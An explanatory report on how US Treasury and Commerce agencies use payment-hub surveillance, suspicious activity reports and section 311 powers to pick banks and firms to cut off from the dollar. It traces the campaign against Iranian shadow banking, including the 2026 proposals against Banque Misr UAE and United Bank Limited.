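# Using transaction surveillance to choose whom to cut off from finance and technology

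## How a payment hub lets a government see transactions and cut off the parties

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government puts on dealings with a foreign country, firm or person, to pressure the target to change its behavior or to limit what it can do. For much of the twentieth century, that usually meant blocking a whole country's trade. Since the early 2000s, the United States has relied increasingly on a narrower method, in which officials name particular banks, companies and people and shut them out of the dollar payment system or American technology.

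The payment system is one place officials look for parties to cut off. A large share of the world's cross-border payments passes through a few intermediaries, or hubs. A hub may be a New York bank that clears dollars for foreign banks, or SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. A government with legal authority over a hub can demand its records and order it to turn customers away.

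Three offices in Washington do most of this work. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, collects reports from banks. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), also in the Treasury, runs the main sanctions lists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign parties need a licence to receive controlled American technology.

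### One payment, start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a shell company in Hong Kong (a firm with no real business of its own) wants to pay $480,000 to another in Dubai. Both companies use local banks that lack direct access to the American payment system, so each bank keeps a correspondent account in New York. A correspondent account is one that a bank holds at another bank so that it can make payments in a currency or country it cannot reach itself.

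The Hong Kong company instructs its bank to make the payment. The bank takes $480,000 out of the company's account and sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent bank in New York. The correspondent takes the same sum out of the Hong Kong bank's account and transfers it to a second New York bank, where the Dubai bank keeps its dollars. This is the only transfer between banks, and it runs over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve operates, or CHIPS, a private clearing system. The second New York bank credits the Dubai bank's account and notifies the Dubai bank, which credits the payee.

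| Who handles the payment | What it can see | How it can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong bank | The sender's registration papers, declared owner and account history | Refuse the instruction, or close the company's account |
| Hong Kong bank's correspondent in New York | Names and account details of both companies, the amount, any stated purpose, and every other payment that the Hong Kong bank sends through it | Reject or freeze this payment, or close the Hong Kong bank's account |
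| Dubai bank's correspondent in New York | The details of this payment, and everything else that reaches the Dubai bank's account there | Reject or freeze this payment, or close the Dubai bank's account |
| Dubai bank | The receiver's papers and declared owner, and where the money goes next | Refuse to credit the company, or close its account |
| SWIFT | The messages that the banks exchange over it | Disconnect a whole bank |

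The New York banks know very little about the two companies, because their customers are the foreign banks and they have never seen a passport or a lease from anyone behind the payment. However, they see payments from many different banks. If thirty unrelated Hong Kong companies at six different banks all pay the same Dubai company, none of the six banks can see the whole pattern, but a New York bank that clears for all six can. Learning about others from a hub's records in this way is hub surveillance, and FinCEN has used it to trace Iranian shadow banking through companies in Hong Kong and Dubai.

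How much a New York bank can see also depends on the message format. Until 2009, two foreign banks could send each other the customers' details directly and send the New York bank only a bank-to-bank transfer that didn't name the customers. SWIFT then introduced a format for these transfers that includes the customers' names.

### The panopticon and the chokepoint

The political scientists Farrell and Newman gave the standard account of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that banks join the network that other banks already use, so a few intermediaries become very well connected and everyone else comes to depend on them. SWIFT, which was not built as an instrument of state power, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it reached more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had no comparable alternative.

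A state with physical access to such a hub, or legal authority over it, can obtain the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect (here, hub surveillance). It can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect (here, denial).

To use a hub on its territory for both surveillance and denial, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to do each. It may have them for only one. On the internet, for example, the United States could oblige American technology companies to hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out of the network. In Europe, privacy law limits how much data commercial internet providers may collect or store, and so how much governments could take from them. In financial messaging, the United States and the European Union together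 have what surveillance and denial require, provided they agree.

Farrell and Newman do not quite claim that states use surveillance to choose whom to cut off. They come closest when they cite the historian Harold James's account of Britain before the First World War, in which planners knew where strategic goods went and how to interrupt them because trade, finance and insurance ran through London. But their list of what a state gains from surveillance covers countering an adversary's moves, negotiating and framing political issues, and does not include choosing whom to cut off.

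Farrell and Newman describe the surveillance of SWIFT data and the expulsion of banks from SWIFT as separate events. The Treasury began to obtain SWIFT data after September 11, 2001 to find terrorists' financial links. The expulsion of Iranian banks in 2012 began with a private campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran. A Senate committee then moved to threaten SWIFT with sanctions, and the EU passed a regulation in March. In their account, no one picked a bank because of something in the SWIFT data. Their evidence establishes that one hub can serve both purposes, but we would have to look at individual decisions to learn whether surveillance made the choice of whom to cut off more accurate.

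### Where the United States gets its view

The largest flow of information comes from banks, which send it without being asked. A US financial institution must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the Treasury, on transactions it finds suspicious. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect involve illegal funds, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file after it detects the facts that call for a report. SARs therefore depend on the judgment of bank staff and leave out payments that nobody at the bank found suspicious.

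Wire records contain more detail, but FinCEN does not routinely receive them, so someone has to request them. For transfers of $3,000 or more, banks must keep identifying details for five years and pass them to the next institution in the chain. The $3,000 threshold dates from 1995, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

Subpoenas are one way the US government gets financial records. OFAC can demand records from anyone subject to US jurisdiction. Under a provision of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 that Congress widened in 2021, the Treasury and the Justice Department can also subpoena a foreign bank for records it keeps abroad if the bank has a correspondent account in the United States. The threat of losing that account pressures the bank to hand over the records. If it neither complies nor goes to court, the government can notify its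 American correspondents, which then have ten business days to close the account.

A less familiar tool fits the Hong Kong example better. Under 31 CFR 1010.360, the Treasury can order selected US institutions to report their dealings with a foreign bank that it names. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2025) describes these orders, which can cover payment instructions in both directions, cheques, loans, stocks, bonds and certificates of deposit. An order can also cover transactions that the US bank completed before learning of it. The Treasury can serve an order directly on the chosen banks without publishing it, and can forbid them to tell the foreign bank or anyone else. It may not use an order to examine the account of an individual customer whom the government is already investigating, so the tool is more useful for studying foreign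 banks than for building a case against one person.

FinCEN's use of these orders is growing from a small base. It issued four between 2019 and 2022, each to nine institutions on average, and 11 between 2022 and 2025, each to an average of ten. About 46,000 American institutions are eligible to receive one. FinCEN's May 2025 notice forecast 40 responses a year, but by July the figure in its request for approval was 240, compared with 84 under the previous approval, according to OMB.report's *Reports of transactions with foreign financial agencies (31 CFR 1010.360)* (2025). Because the forecast changed so much in two months, it is a poor guide to volume, and the count of orders is more reliable.

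SWIFT's own archive would give the US Treasury the widest view of transactions, but the law bars its use for most sanctions work. In 1992, SWIFT refused a request for access from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. After September 11, it complied with Treasury subpoenas. Farrell and Newman explain that it could hardly resist them because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. SWIFT later moved its storage of European messages out of the United States, so the Treasury needed a treaty to get them. Article 5 of the resulting 2010 EU-US agreement allows the Treasury to use the data only to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism or its financing. Every search must be based on existing evidence that its subject has a link to terrorism, and the agreement prohibits data mining.

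An analyst investigating a Hong Kong company that buys parts for a missile programme can search that archive for the company's name only if the case also involves terrorism. For most targeting related to Russia or North Korea, officials have to work from suspicious activity reports, wire records, subpoenas, special orders, and information from intelligence agencies and allied governments.

### Four ways to cut a party off

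Designation is the best-known way to cut off a party. OFAC puts a person, firm or bank on a sanctions list, which blocks their assets and bars dealings with them. The block extends automatically to any company in which listed parties own half or more. If OFAC designates the Dubai company, both New York banks must freeze the next payment that names it.

Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even outside US jurisdiction, so they reach parties who never touch a New York account. Under Executive Order 14114 of December 2023, foreign banks could lose their correspondent accounts if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A Dubai bank could settle such a payment in dirhams and still be at risk. Fear of these penalties leads many banks to overcomply by dropping customers the law would let them keep.

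The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled technology without a licence. A listed company can still receive dollars, but American suppliers, and foreign suppliers of goods that US rules cover, must stop shipping to it.

Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can find a foreign bank to be "of primary money laundering concern" and impose up to five special measures. Measure one requires US institutions to keep records of certain transactions and report them. Measure two requires them to find out who really owns certain foreign-held accounts. Measures three and four require them to identify the foreign bank's customers who use its American accounts. Three covers accounts that those customers can draw on directly, and four covers ordinary correspondent accounts. Measure five, the only one that can deny access, bans correspondent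 accounts for the foreign bank or puts conditions on them. The Treasury can impose it only by regulation, after consulting the State Department, the Justice Department and the Federal Reserve.

Congress thus put both powers in one statute. Officials worried about the Hong Kong bank could in principle order reports on its payments and use them to decide whether a ban was justified. They can also impose measure five without ordering reports first.

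The Hong Kong bank could get around a ban if it were able to use another foreign bank's New York account. To prevent this, US institutions must notify their foreign correspondents that they may not give the listed banks access, and must document that they did so, according to a summary by the regulatory site PolicyRisk. The rules it summarizes cover the Commercial Bank of Syria, Bank of Dandong in China, Al-Huda Bank in Iraq, and the banks of North Korea and Iran.

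### From a suspicious payment to a listing

Now suppose the Dubai company is a front company, a firm that transacts under its own name on behalf of a hidden party. The hidden party here is a missile maker already under sanctions.

Monitoring software at a bank in New York flags the $480,000 payment, perhaps because the sending company is three months old and the stated purpose is "general goods". An analyst then decides whether there is an innocent explanation. If there isn't, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) within 30 days, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Cases can also begin with a seized shipment or a tip from an ally.

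Analysts in the Treasury do the linking. At FinCEN, they search reports from many banks for the same names, addresses and telephone numbers, and OFAC's investigators add company registers, shipping data and classified intelligence. If information is missing, they can ask the banks for more. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, for example, FinCEN sends banks the names of people and firms that investigators suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. The banks then have two weeks to say whether they have dealt with them.

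OFAC's investigators then write a memorandum on the evidence, which must tie the company to a criterion in a presidential order, for example that it acted on behalf of the listed missile maker. They need reason to believe this, a much lower standard than a criminal prosecutor must meet, and they can rely on secret material that the company will never see. Lawyers at the Treasury and the Justice Department review the file in case the company sues. A judge would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence, and would generally defer to the agency on national security.

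Consultation includes the State Department and any other agency with a stake. At this stage, the goals of monitoring a company and cutting it off can conflict. An intelligence service that is learning a lot from the Dubai company's account may prefer to keep it open, because listing the company will end the transactions and may reveal how the government got its information.

OFAC publishes the listing without warning the company, since a warning would give the company time to empty its accounts. The entry includes the company's name, aliases, address and registration number. Banks around the world load it into their screening software, which compares the names on each payment with those on the list. When a New York bank finds a match, it freezes the money and reports to OFAC within ten business days. OFAC can fine a bank that lets a listed company's payment through, even if nobody at the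 bank knew the company was involved.

The law sets deadlines for the private banks' work at the start and end of this process, but not for the government's work in between. The Treasury does not routinely publish how long that work takes. The targets move quickly, even though the lack of a government deadline suggests they don't need to. Anyone can register a new Hong Kong company online within a day, and screening software will not flag a name that is not yet on any list.

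### What happens when the bank isn't looking

All of this assumes that the New York bank is vigilant. In the Hong Kong example, it cannot vet the two companies, so American law requires it to vet the Hong Kong bank. It must consider which markets that bank serves, how well its home country supervises it, what its record on money laundering is, and what the account is for. It must also check periodically whether the payments match the account's stated purpose.

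In October 2026 Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, admitted willful violations of anti-money-laundering rules. "Willful" in these civil cases includes reckless disregard. FinCEN dates the conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. The Treasury's account, in Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions Penalties* (2026), lists three failures: an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, missing due diligence on foreign banks' correspondent accounts, and missing suspicious activity reports. The bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late. Over $1 billion of that was linked to matters the government ranks as priorities, including Chinese money laundering networks.

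The $5 billion covers all kinds of suspicious activity, so it does not measure what went unseen in the correspondent accounts alone. A suspicious activity report filed late can still help an analyst map a network, but it is little use for stopping a shell company that closed two years ago.

Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* (2026) that Treasury investigators also concluded that the bank had relied heavily on law enforcement inquiries and other banks' warnings to spot suspicious activity, instead of on its own systems. This is a problem for the wider arrangement because the government relies on banks to tell it where to look. The bank told reporters that it had invested billions in compliance and was well along in fixing the problems.

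FinCEN set the penalty at $1.2 billion. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* (2026) explains that FinCEN credited $750 million of that to a separate fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. OFAC added $11.6 million for 475 apparent sanctions violations.

Regulators have faulted other institutions besides Bank of America. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against another bank, CFSB, which in several instances had not determined whether it held correspondent accounts for foreign institutions. Its software had also closed a very high percentage of alerts automatically. Another law firm, Troutman, reports a FinCEN penalty on a broker-dealer that failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 foreign currency wires, worth over $10 billion. The broker-dealer had already been fined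 in 2018 for similar lapses.

What the government can see also depends on what the law requires banks to record. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold from $3,000 to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and FinCEN proposed the same change to the threshold for passing transfer details to other banks. They received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned of costs to small institutions and of migrants' remittances moving to channels with less oversight. The agencies withdrew the plan on November 9, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

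The plan would have increased the number of records that officials could later demand, without requiring any new reports to FinCEN. An order under 31 CFR 1010.360 can reach past transactions only through records that a bank had to keep or kept anyway. The plan's withdrawal makes no difference for a $480,000 payment, but it means that records of small transfers will remain as limited as before.

A month earlier FinCEN (2026) had dropped two proposals on cryptocurrency as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda. One would have required records and reports on certain transfers involving wallets that customers hold themselves. The other was a section 311 special measure on mixing services, which pool many users' coins to hide who paid whom. It would have required reports on mixing transactions but not banned them.

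Enforcement against the banks may also loosen. According to the law firm Pillsbury, FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to take significant supervisory action against a bank with an established anti-money-laundering programme only for significant or systemic failures in carrying it out. Such failures would presumably still include seven years of lapses at the country's second-largest bank.

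## Iran: from private warnings to bankers in 2006 to a ranking of banks in 2026

American officials have spent twenty years trying to push Iran out of the dollar system. They started in 2006, when Stuart Levey, then the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, began visiting foreign banks with colleagues to show them evidence of their own Iranian dealings. Levey could not order a German or Japanese bank to drop a customer, but after such a meeting the bank could no longer claim ignorance, and it could lose its New York account. Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and HSBC all cut back their Iranian business over the next two years.

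Meanwhile, the Treasury acted against Iranian banks one at a time. In September 2006 it barred Bank Saderat from even indirect access to American banks, accusing it of moving money to Hezbollah. The Treasury designated Bank Sepah in January 2007 over missile procurement, and Bank Melli that October.

This approach required a lot of information, because officials needed something specific to show each banker. The SWIFT disconnection of March 2012 required much less. SWIFT cut off the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, which stopped all their SWIFT messages, whether about missile parts or medicine.

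When a bank leaves a hub, the hub stops recording its transactions. There is little public evidence of how much information Washington lost this way. In its annual review for 2010, SWIFT counted about two million messages to and from Iranian institutions, which gives some idea of the scale, but neither SWIFT nor the Treasury has published an estimate of what analysts could no longer see. Even with access, analysts could search such messages only in terrorism cases.

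There is better evidence that pressure drove Iranian business into hiding even before the disconnection. The Treasury said in 2007 that Bank Melli had asked other banks to take its name off payments. In January 2009 the British bank Lloyds TSB agreed to forfeit $350 million after admitting that its staff had removed details from Iranian and Sudanese customers' payment messages so that filters at American banks wouldn't catch them. The New York banks handled the money without knowing whose it was.

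US rules now bar Iranian banks from American correspondent accounts, even indirectly. Iran's dollar business therefore runs through companies in other countries, which keep their accounts at non-Iranian banks. Finding those companies is much harder than adding Bank Melli to a sanctions list.

### How FinCEN found $9 billion

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking*, published in October 2025, is the most detailed public account of that search. FinCEN uses "shadow banking" to mean the network of front companies, banks and money exchangers through which Iran moves funds to evade sanctions.

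The money usually comes from oil. Small independent refineries in China buy most of Iran's exports, and trading companies in places like Dubai and Singapore handle the sales. Some of the proceeds go to shell companies in Hong Kong, which mostly keep their money in non-resident accounts at banks in China. The Hong Kong companies then send dollars through American correspondent accounts to other shell companies in Dubai.

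FinCEN looked for such transfers in the records for 2024. It started with suspicious activity reports that banks filed between February 2024 and July 2025. It then added reports from US institutions on the correspondent transactions of foreign institutions that FinCEN had specified. These sound very much like the reports required by orders under 31 CFR 1010.360.

It then dropped every transaction under $500,000, a threshold it chose based on its earlier research on Iranian networks. The $480,000 payment from Hong Kong to Dubai in the earlier example would have been excluded. It also removed transactions where a bank had described a link to Iran that FinCEN couldn't corroborate from other reports or public sources. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, an average of about $4.4 million each.

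Companies in the UAE, nearly all of them in Dubai, sent or received 71 percent of the money. Hong Kong companies sent or received 53 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a payment from Hong Kong to Dubai counts towards both. Likely shell companies were involved in about $5 billion of the total, and oil companies with possible Iranian links in about $4 billion. Smaller sums went through shipping firms, investment companies and suspected buyers of controlled technology.

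In the analysis, 166 companies with links to Iran conducted 95 percent of the activity, at an average of around $50 million each. That number is the most useful one in the analysis for choosing targets, because an official who knows the companies' names could in theory target nearly all of the detected flow and leave the many thousands of other companies in Dubai and Hong Kong alone. Without the names, the official would have to target a whole bank or trade route.

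The real network is probably less concentrated than this. The $500,000 floor removes companies that make many small payments, and the corroboration step removes companies about which little is known. Banks are also more likely to report a company that has already attracted attention. Shell companies are cheap to replace, and the newest payments in the analysis were ten months old when it came out, so some of the 166 had presumably shut down by then.

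FinCEN warns that the reports omit whatever the banks missed and can also overstate the problem, because they may include attempted payments, transfers between accounts, lawful business by a suspicious customer, and amendments to earlier reports. It also warns that some of the companies that dealt with the Iranian fronts may not have known who they were. FinCEN calls a company a "likely" shell if it has several warning signs, such as no verifiable business or an address shared with many other firms, but it hasn't confirmed that these companies are shells.

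Another gap, which FinCEN doesn't mention, is that Bank of America's lapses ran until July 2025, the last month of reports that FinCEN used.

Some companies in the data ended up on the sanctions list. One Hong Kong oil company, which OFAC later designated, sent nearly $300 million to a likely shell company between February and August 2024. FinCEN doesn't say whether the payment records led OFAC to the oil company or only confirmed what OFAC knew from elsewhere.

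### The case against Banque Misr UAE

The link between surveillance and exclusion from finance became much more explicit in August 2026. On August 24 the Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast. Its *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* describes the operation as a whole-of-government campaign to cut Iran's financial connections around the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a major announcement of sanctions on a financial institution within the week. However, the Treasury sanctioned no financial institution with immediate effect, as the law firm Debevoise noted in *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Instead, on August 28, FinCEN proposed a section 311 ban on the five UAE branches of Egypt's state-owned Banque Misr.

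FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE as a Financial Institution* (2026) identifies 103 potential front companies that moved about $1.8 billion through accounts at Banque Misr's UAE branches between January 2024 and June 2026, including about $520 million in the most recent 12 months. The branches have about $6 billion in assets and reach the dollar through three direct correspondent relationships with US institutions. FinCEN wrote that its awareness of the threats from the branches' customers "prompted this action", and much of what it knew about those customers came from payments. Farrell and Newman's history of SWIFT contains no comparable case of an agency saying that it chose a bank because of what it knew about the bank's customers.

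FinCEN also briefly explained why it picked this bank. It looked at suspected Iranian shadow banking between June 2025 and June 2026, and found that Banque Misr UAE had a "concerningly high percentage" of it relative to its assets. "High" implies a comparison with other banks, so FinCEN presumably has something like a ranking. But it didn't publish the percentage for Banque Misr UAE or the figures for any other bank.

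The other numbers allow a rough estimate. Dividing $520 million by $6 billion gives about 9 percent.

The ratio is odd because it compares a year's payments with what a bank owns on a single day. A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities, and money can pass through an account without adding much to them. If customers of a bank with $6 billion in assets sent $60 billion in payments over the year, $520 million of suspect money would be less than 1 percent of the total. The share of payments that look suspicious would better measure how much a bank depends on Iranian business.

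Still, some adjustment for size makes sense. If FinCEN ranked banks by the amount of suspect money alone, the biggest banks would tend to rank highest because they handle the most money. Dividing by assets picks out small banks with a lot of suspect business, and cutting off a small bank does less damage. FinCEN describes the branches as relatively small and expects the ban to have minimal impact on the international payment system.

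The drawback of this ratio is that a very large bank is almost certain to pass. A bank with $1 trillion in assets would need about $87 billion of suspect Iranian payments in a year to match Banque Misr UAE, nearly ten times the total FinCEN found in 2024. This matters for China because, in the 2024 data, Hong Kong shell companies sent about $3.7 billion from accounts there, far more than the front companies moved through Banque Misr UAE. Yet the Treasury listed Switzerland, Türkiye, the UAE, Russia and the Seychelles, but not China, as countries where it had moved against Iran's banking facilitators, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast' as Iran's Rial Hits* (2026). The ratio is unlikely to be the only reason for China's absence, since cutting off a major Chinese bank would be a serious step for both the US and Chinese economies.

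FinCEN named only three of the 103 companies. Alpa Trading FZCO, which FinCEN says helped buy products for Iran's defence ministry and Revolutionary Guards, accounts for over $32 million. Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, which an Iranian exchange house used, accounts for over $29 million. For the third, Midas Oil Trading, FinCEN found one payment of just over $1 million and relied on press reports for the company's connection to Iran's supreme leader. The three companies account for about $62 million, so outsiders can examine the evidence for roughly 3 percent of the $1.8 billion.

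The Naba Alzaki payments ran from March to July 2025, but OFAC didn't designate the company until July 2026, so checking sanctions lists would not have led the branches to stop them. A careful bank might still have spotted the company. FinCEN calls the branches' controls inadequate but doesn't describe what was wrong with them.

### The flow was already falling

The $1.8 billion covers 30 months. Subtracting the last year's $520 million leaves about $1.28 billion for the first 18 months, or $71 million a month. The average for the last 12 months was $43 million a month, about 40 percent less.

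So the branches were handling less suspected Iranian money well before FinCEN proposed to cut them off. Any further decline could not be attributed entirely to the proposal.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Banque Misr may have tightened its checks. The United States began a "maximum pressure" campaign against Iran in February 2025, and FinCEN warned American banks about shadow banking that June. OFAC designated Alpa Trading in September, which should have ended at least that company's dollar payments. Other customers may have switched to another bank or currency.

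Part of the drop in early 2026 may not be real, because reports of suspicious payments arrive late and newer front companies have left less evidence for analysts to find. FinCEN's study of 2024 included reports from July 2025, seven months after the last payment it covered. When FinCEN proposed the ban on Banque Misr UAE, the newest payments in its data were only two months old.

### Only the branches in the UAE

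The proposal covers two Banque Misr branches in Dubai and one each in Abu Dhabi, Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah. It expressly excludes the Egyptian parent and all its other operations. A Treasury official told reporters that the bank could go on making dollar transactions through Cairo and its other foreign branches, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Those branches include Paris, Frankfurt, Riyadh, Beirut and Djibouti.

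This spares a large state bank and its Egyptian customers, but it leaves an obvious way round the ban. Besides sending the usual notices to correspondents, US institutions would have to screen foreign banks' payments for any mention of the UAE branches. The screening should catch a payment from Dubai that the bank reroutes through Cairo, as long as the message names the Dubai branch. It would not stop a front company from opening its own account in Cairo.

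Within the UAE, the proposal is indiscriminate. A Sharjah importer who has never dealt with Iran would be unable to make dollar payments through the branches, just like the 103 suspected fronts. FinCEN concedes that it lacks "fulsome insight" into how much legitimate business the branches do. It assumes that "a portion" of their business is legitimate and concludes that the risk outweighs it, whatever its size. It adds that the branches could still do business in other currencies.

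FinCEN estimated the cost to American banks, but not the cost to the importer in Sharjah. It expects about 128 institutions to spend eight hours each on compliance in the first year, for a total of $130,079.

Some of this ignorance is unavoidable, because an American correspondent sees dollar payments, not salary accounts in dirhams or mortgages in Abu Dhabi. But the dollar business is what the ban would end, and the three correspondents have records of what passed through their accounts. FinCEN could have ordered them to report those transactions under 31 CFR 1010.360 and worked out what share looked suspicious, but it hasn't said whether it did.

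### Why FinCEN didn't just keep watching

The notice explains why FinCEN decided against the information-only measures in section 311, which would have left the accounts open. Measure two applies to accounts in the United States, but these companies have their accounts in the UAE. FinCEN thought measures one, three and four would fail because a front company gives its own name and hides its real owner. It also considered letting the accounts continue under conditions, but decided the branches' controls were too weak for that to work.

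It argued more broadly that it already knew about the problem, and that more reports would burden American banks while the money kept moving. At the past year's rate, each month of further study would let another $43 million through. This argument seems right as far as it goes, since at some point officials know enough to act and more detail isn't worth the wait.

The argument about false names is less convincing. In its 2025 study, FinCEN used just this kind of information, such as recent registration, shared addresses and common trading partners, to identify likely shell companies. A front company can hide its owner much more easily than it can hide whom it pays. With more reports, FinCEN might also have learned how much of the branches' business was legitimate, which it admits it doesn't know.

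FinCEN also doesn't mention what information it would lose under a ban. The three accounts are one place where American institutions can watch these companies' dollar payments. Once the accounts close, the companies will look for new banks, perhaps under new names, and analysts will have to find them again. The law requires FinCEN to consider how a ban would affect national security, and under that heading it lists three benefits: closing the branches' access, making it harder for them to help illicit finance, and raising awareness of how sanctions evasion works.

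The loss of information might be small if a Hong Kong company keeps sending dollars to Dubai through other banks, because an analyst who already knows the sender can look for its new payees. But if the customers switch to dirhams, yuan or cryptocurrency, the American correspondent banks will no longer see their payments.

Section 311 makes this more likely because, unlike an OFAC listing, a section 311 proposal freezes nothing and gives everyone advance notice. The 100 suspected front companies that FinCEN didn't name have had since August 28 to guess that they are among the 103 and move their money.

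### The manager at the Bur Dubai branch

On December 2, 2026, FinCEN proposed the same kind of ban on the UAE branches of United Bank Limited, a Pakistani bank. IANS's *US Treasury proposes cutting UAE branches of Pakistani bank off from dollar* (2026) reports that FinCEN found 18 potential front companies, which moved over $775 million through the branches since January 2024. About $495 million of that moved between August 2025 and August 2026. The branches have at least three correspondent relationships with American institutions.

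In FinCEN's examples, the branches processed over $105 million for Etana Trading and over $47 million for Shipza Shipping. Both companies, which OFAC had designated in July 2025, are part of a network that the Treasury attributes to Mohammad Hossein Shamkhani, whose companies it accuses of laundering billions from Iranian oil sales. The two sums make up about a fifth of the suspect total, so the public case against the branches is easier to assess than the one against Banque Misr UAE.

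| | Banque Misr UAE | United Bank Limited UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected front companies | 103 | 18 |
| Suspect payments since January 2024 | About $1.8 billion | Over $775 million |
| Average per company | About $17 million | About $43 million |
| Latest year in the notice | About $520 million | About $495 million |
| Share of the total in the published examples | About 3 percent | About 20 percent |
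| Employees of the bank sanctioned on the same day | None | One |

The most interesting difference is that OFAC sanctioned an employee, Omer Farooq Butt, a client relationship manager at the bank's Bur Dubai branch. The Treasury alleges that Butt used fraudulent verification documents and inside information to help Iranian networks get past the bank's checks, and told them to lie about what their companies did.

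A correspondent bank in New York might have seen in its records that a Dubai trading company received $5 million, but it could not have seen a manager in Dubai telling the company how to fill in a form. That part of the case presumably came from an informant, intercepted messages or internal bank documents. Investigators can use transaction records to identify a bank with a problem, but they may need other intelligence to find out who is responsible.

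It also raises the question of why all seven UAE branches should lose access. If Butt was the main way into the bank, removing that one manager might have fixed much of the problem. Otherwise, more people at the bank were involved or its controls were very poor, but the Treasury has publicly accused only Butt. As with Banque Misr, the ban would not apply to the rest of the bank, including the Pakistani parent and the branches in Qatar and Bahrain.

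Bessent said on the day of the announcement that the Treasury had "mapped the full reach of Tehran's financial networks". This claim is hard to reconcile with FinCEN's own warning that its reports are not a complete picture, or with its habit of writing "potential" before "front companies".

The Treasury doesn't always start with a proposal, and the amount of money doesn't seem to determine how severe its action is. In the same campaign, OFAC designated Golden Global Bank in Türkiye outright. US Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* puts the bank's transactions for the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards at tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the totals at the two UAE operations. The Treasury probably acted more severely because it had evidence of a more direct link. Designating Banque Misr would also have penalized the state bank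 of a friendly country, while section 311 let FinCEN single out five branches.

### What has happened since

Neither proposal appears to be law yet. FinCEN's notice on Banque Misr UAE was due for publication on September 1, so comments were due by about October 1. *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat* (Njiraini, 2026) still described the action as a threat on November 13, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December. That isn't unusually slow, since FinCEN took five months to finalize its rule on Al-Huda Bank in Iraq, from the proposal on January 31, 2024, to publication in the Federal Register (2024) on July 3. At that pace, a decision on Banque Misr UAE would come in early February 2027. Comments on United Bank Limited will probably close in early January.

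Banque Misr said its UAE branches were operating as usual and that it was working with the central banks of Egypt and the UAE, according to Egypt Independent's *Banque Misr says UAE branches operating normally* (2026). The UAE's central bank ordered an urgent review of the branches, as Ata reported in *Banque Misr under urgent UAE review following US money-laundering concern*. By mid-September, Banque Misr had enlisted financiers, diplomats and Gulf allies to lobby against the ban, according to Africa Intelligence's *Banque Misr races to avert US blacklisting over Iran-linked transactions* (2026).

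United Bank Limited responded more cautiously, saying that it had started an internal investigation and would send the American authorities a full response during the comment period, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pakistani bank launches probe over Iran transactions*. The UAE's central bank said that United Bank's branches would keep operating, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank says all branches of Pakistan's United Bank to continue* (2026).

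A proposal can do damage even if it never becomes a rule. The Treasury warned in *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* that banks around the world faced "heightened sanctions risk" from their exposure to Banque Misr UAE. An American correspondent bank could reasonably close the account without waiting for an order. None of the three correspondents has publicly said whether it has done so.

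The figures for the two banks are some evidence that suspect money moved from Banque Misr UAE to United Bank Limited. If the $775 million at United Bank Limited covers the period up to August 2026, its monthly suspect flow rose by roughly $25 million, from about $15 million before August 2025 to about $40 million afterwards. Over much the same period, the monthly flow at Banque Misr UAE fell by $28 million.

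No public evidence links the fall at Banque Misr to the rise at United Bank Limited, and the customers that FinCEN gave as examples at the two banks are different companies. The money that left Banque Misr could have gone to other banks in Dubai, and new oil sales could have produced the increase at United Bank Limited. FinCEN could check whether the companies that used to pay Banque Misr's customers later began paying United Bank Limited's. Even if they did, it wouldn't tell us how well the August 2026 proposal worked, because nearly all of the fall and rise happened before it.

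The Treasury claims that the campaign as a whole has had dramatic effects on Iran. After 100 days it counted more than 280 sanctioned targets. It said that the rial had fallen to about 3 million to the dollar in late November, losing over 60 percent of its value in less than a year, and that Iran had stopped loading oil onto ships. According to the Treasury's account in Newsroom America, Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's licence, the UAE restricted Bank Melli's local branches, and Bank Sepah's British arm collapsed. The Treasury had singled out the same three Iranian banks in 2006 and 2007.

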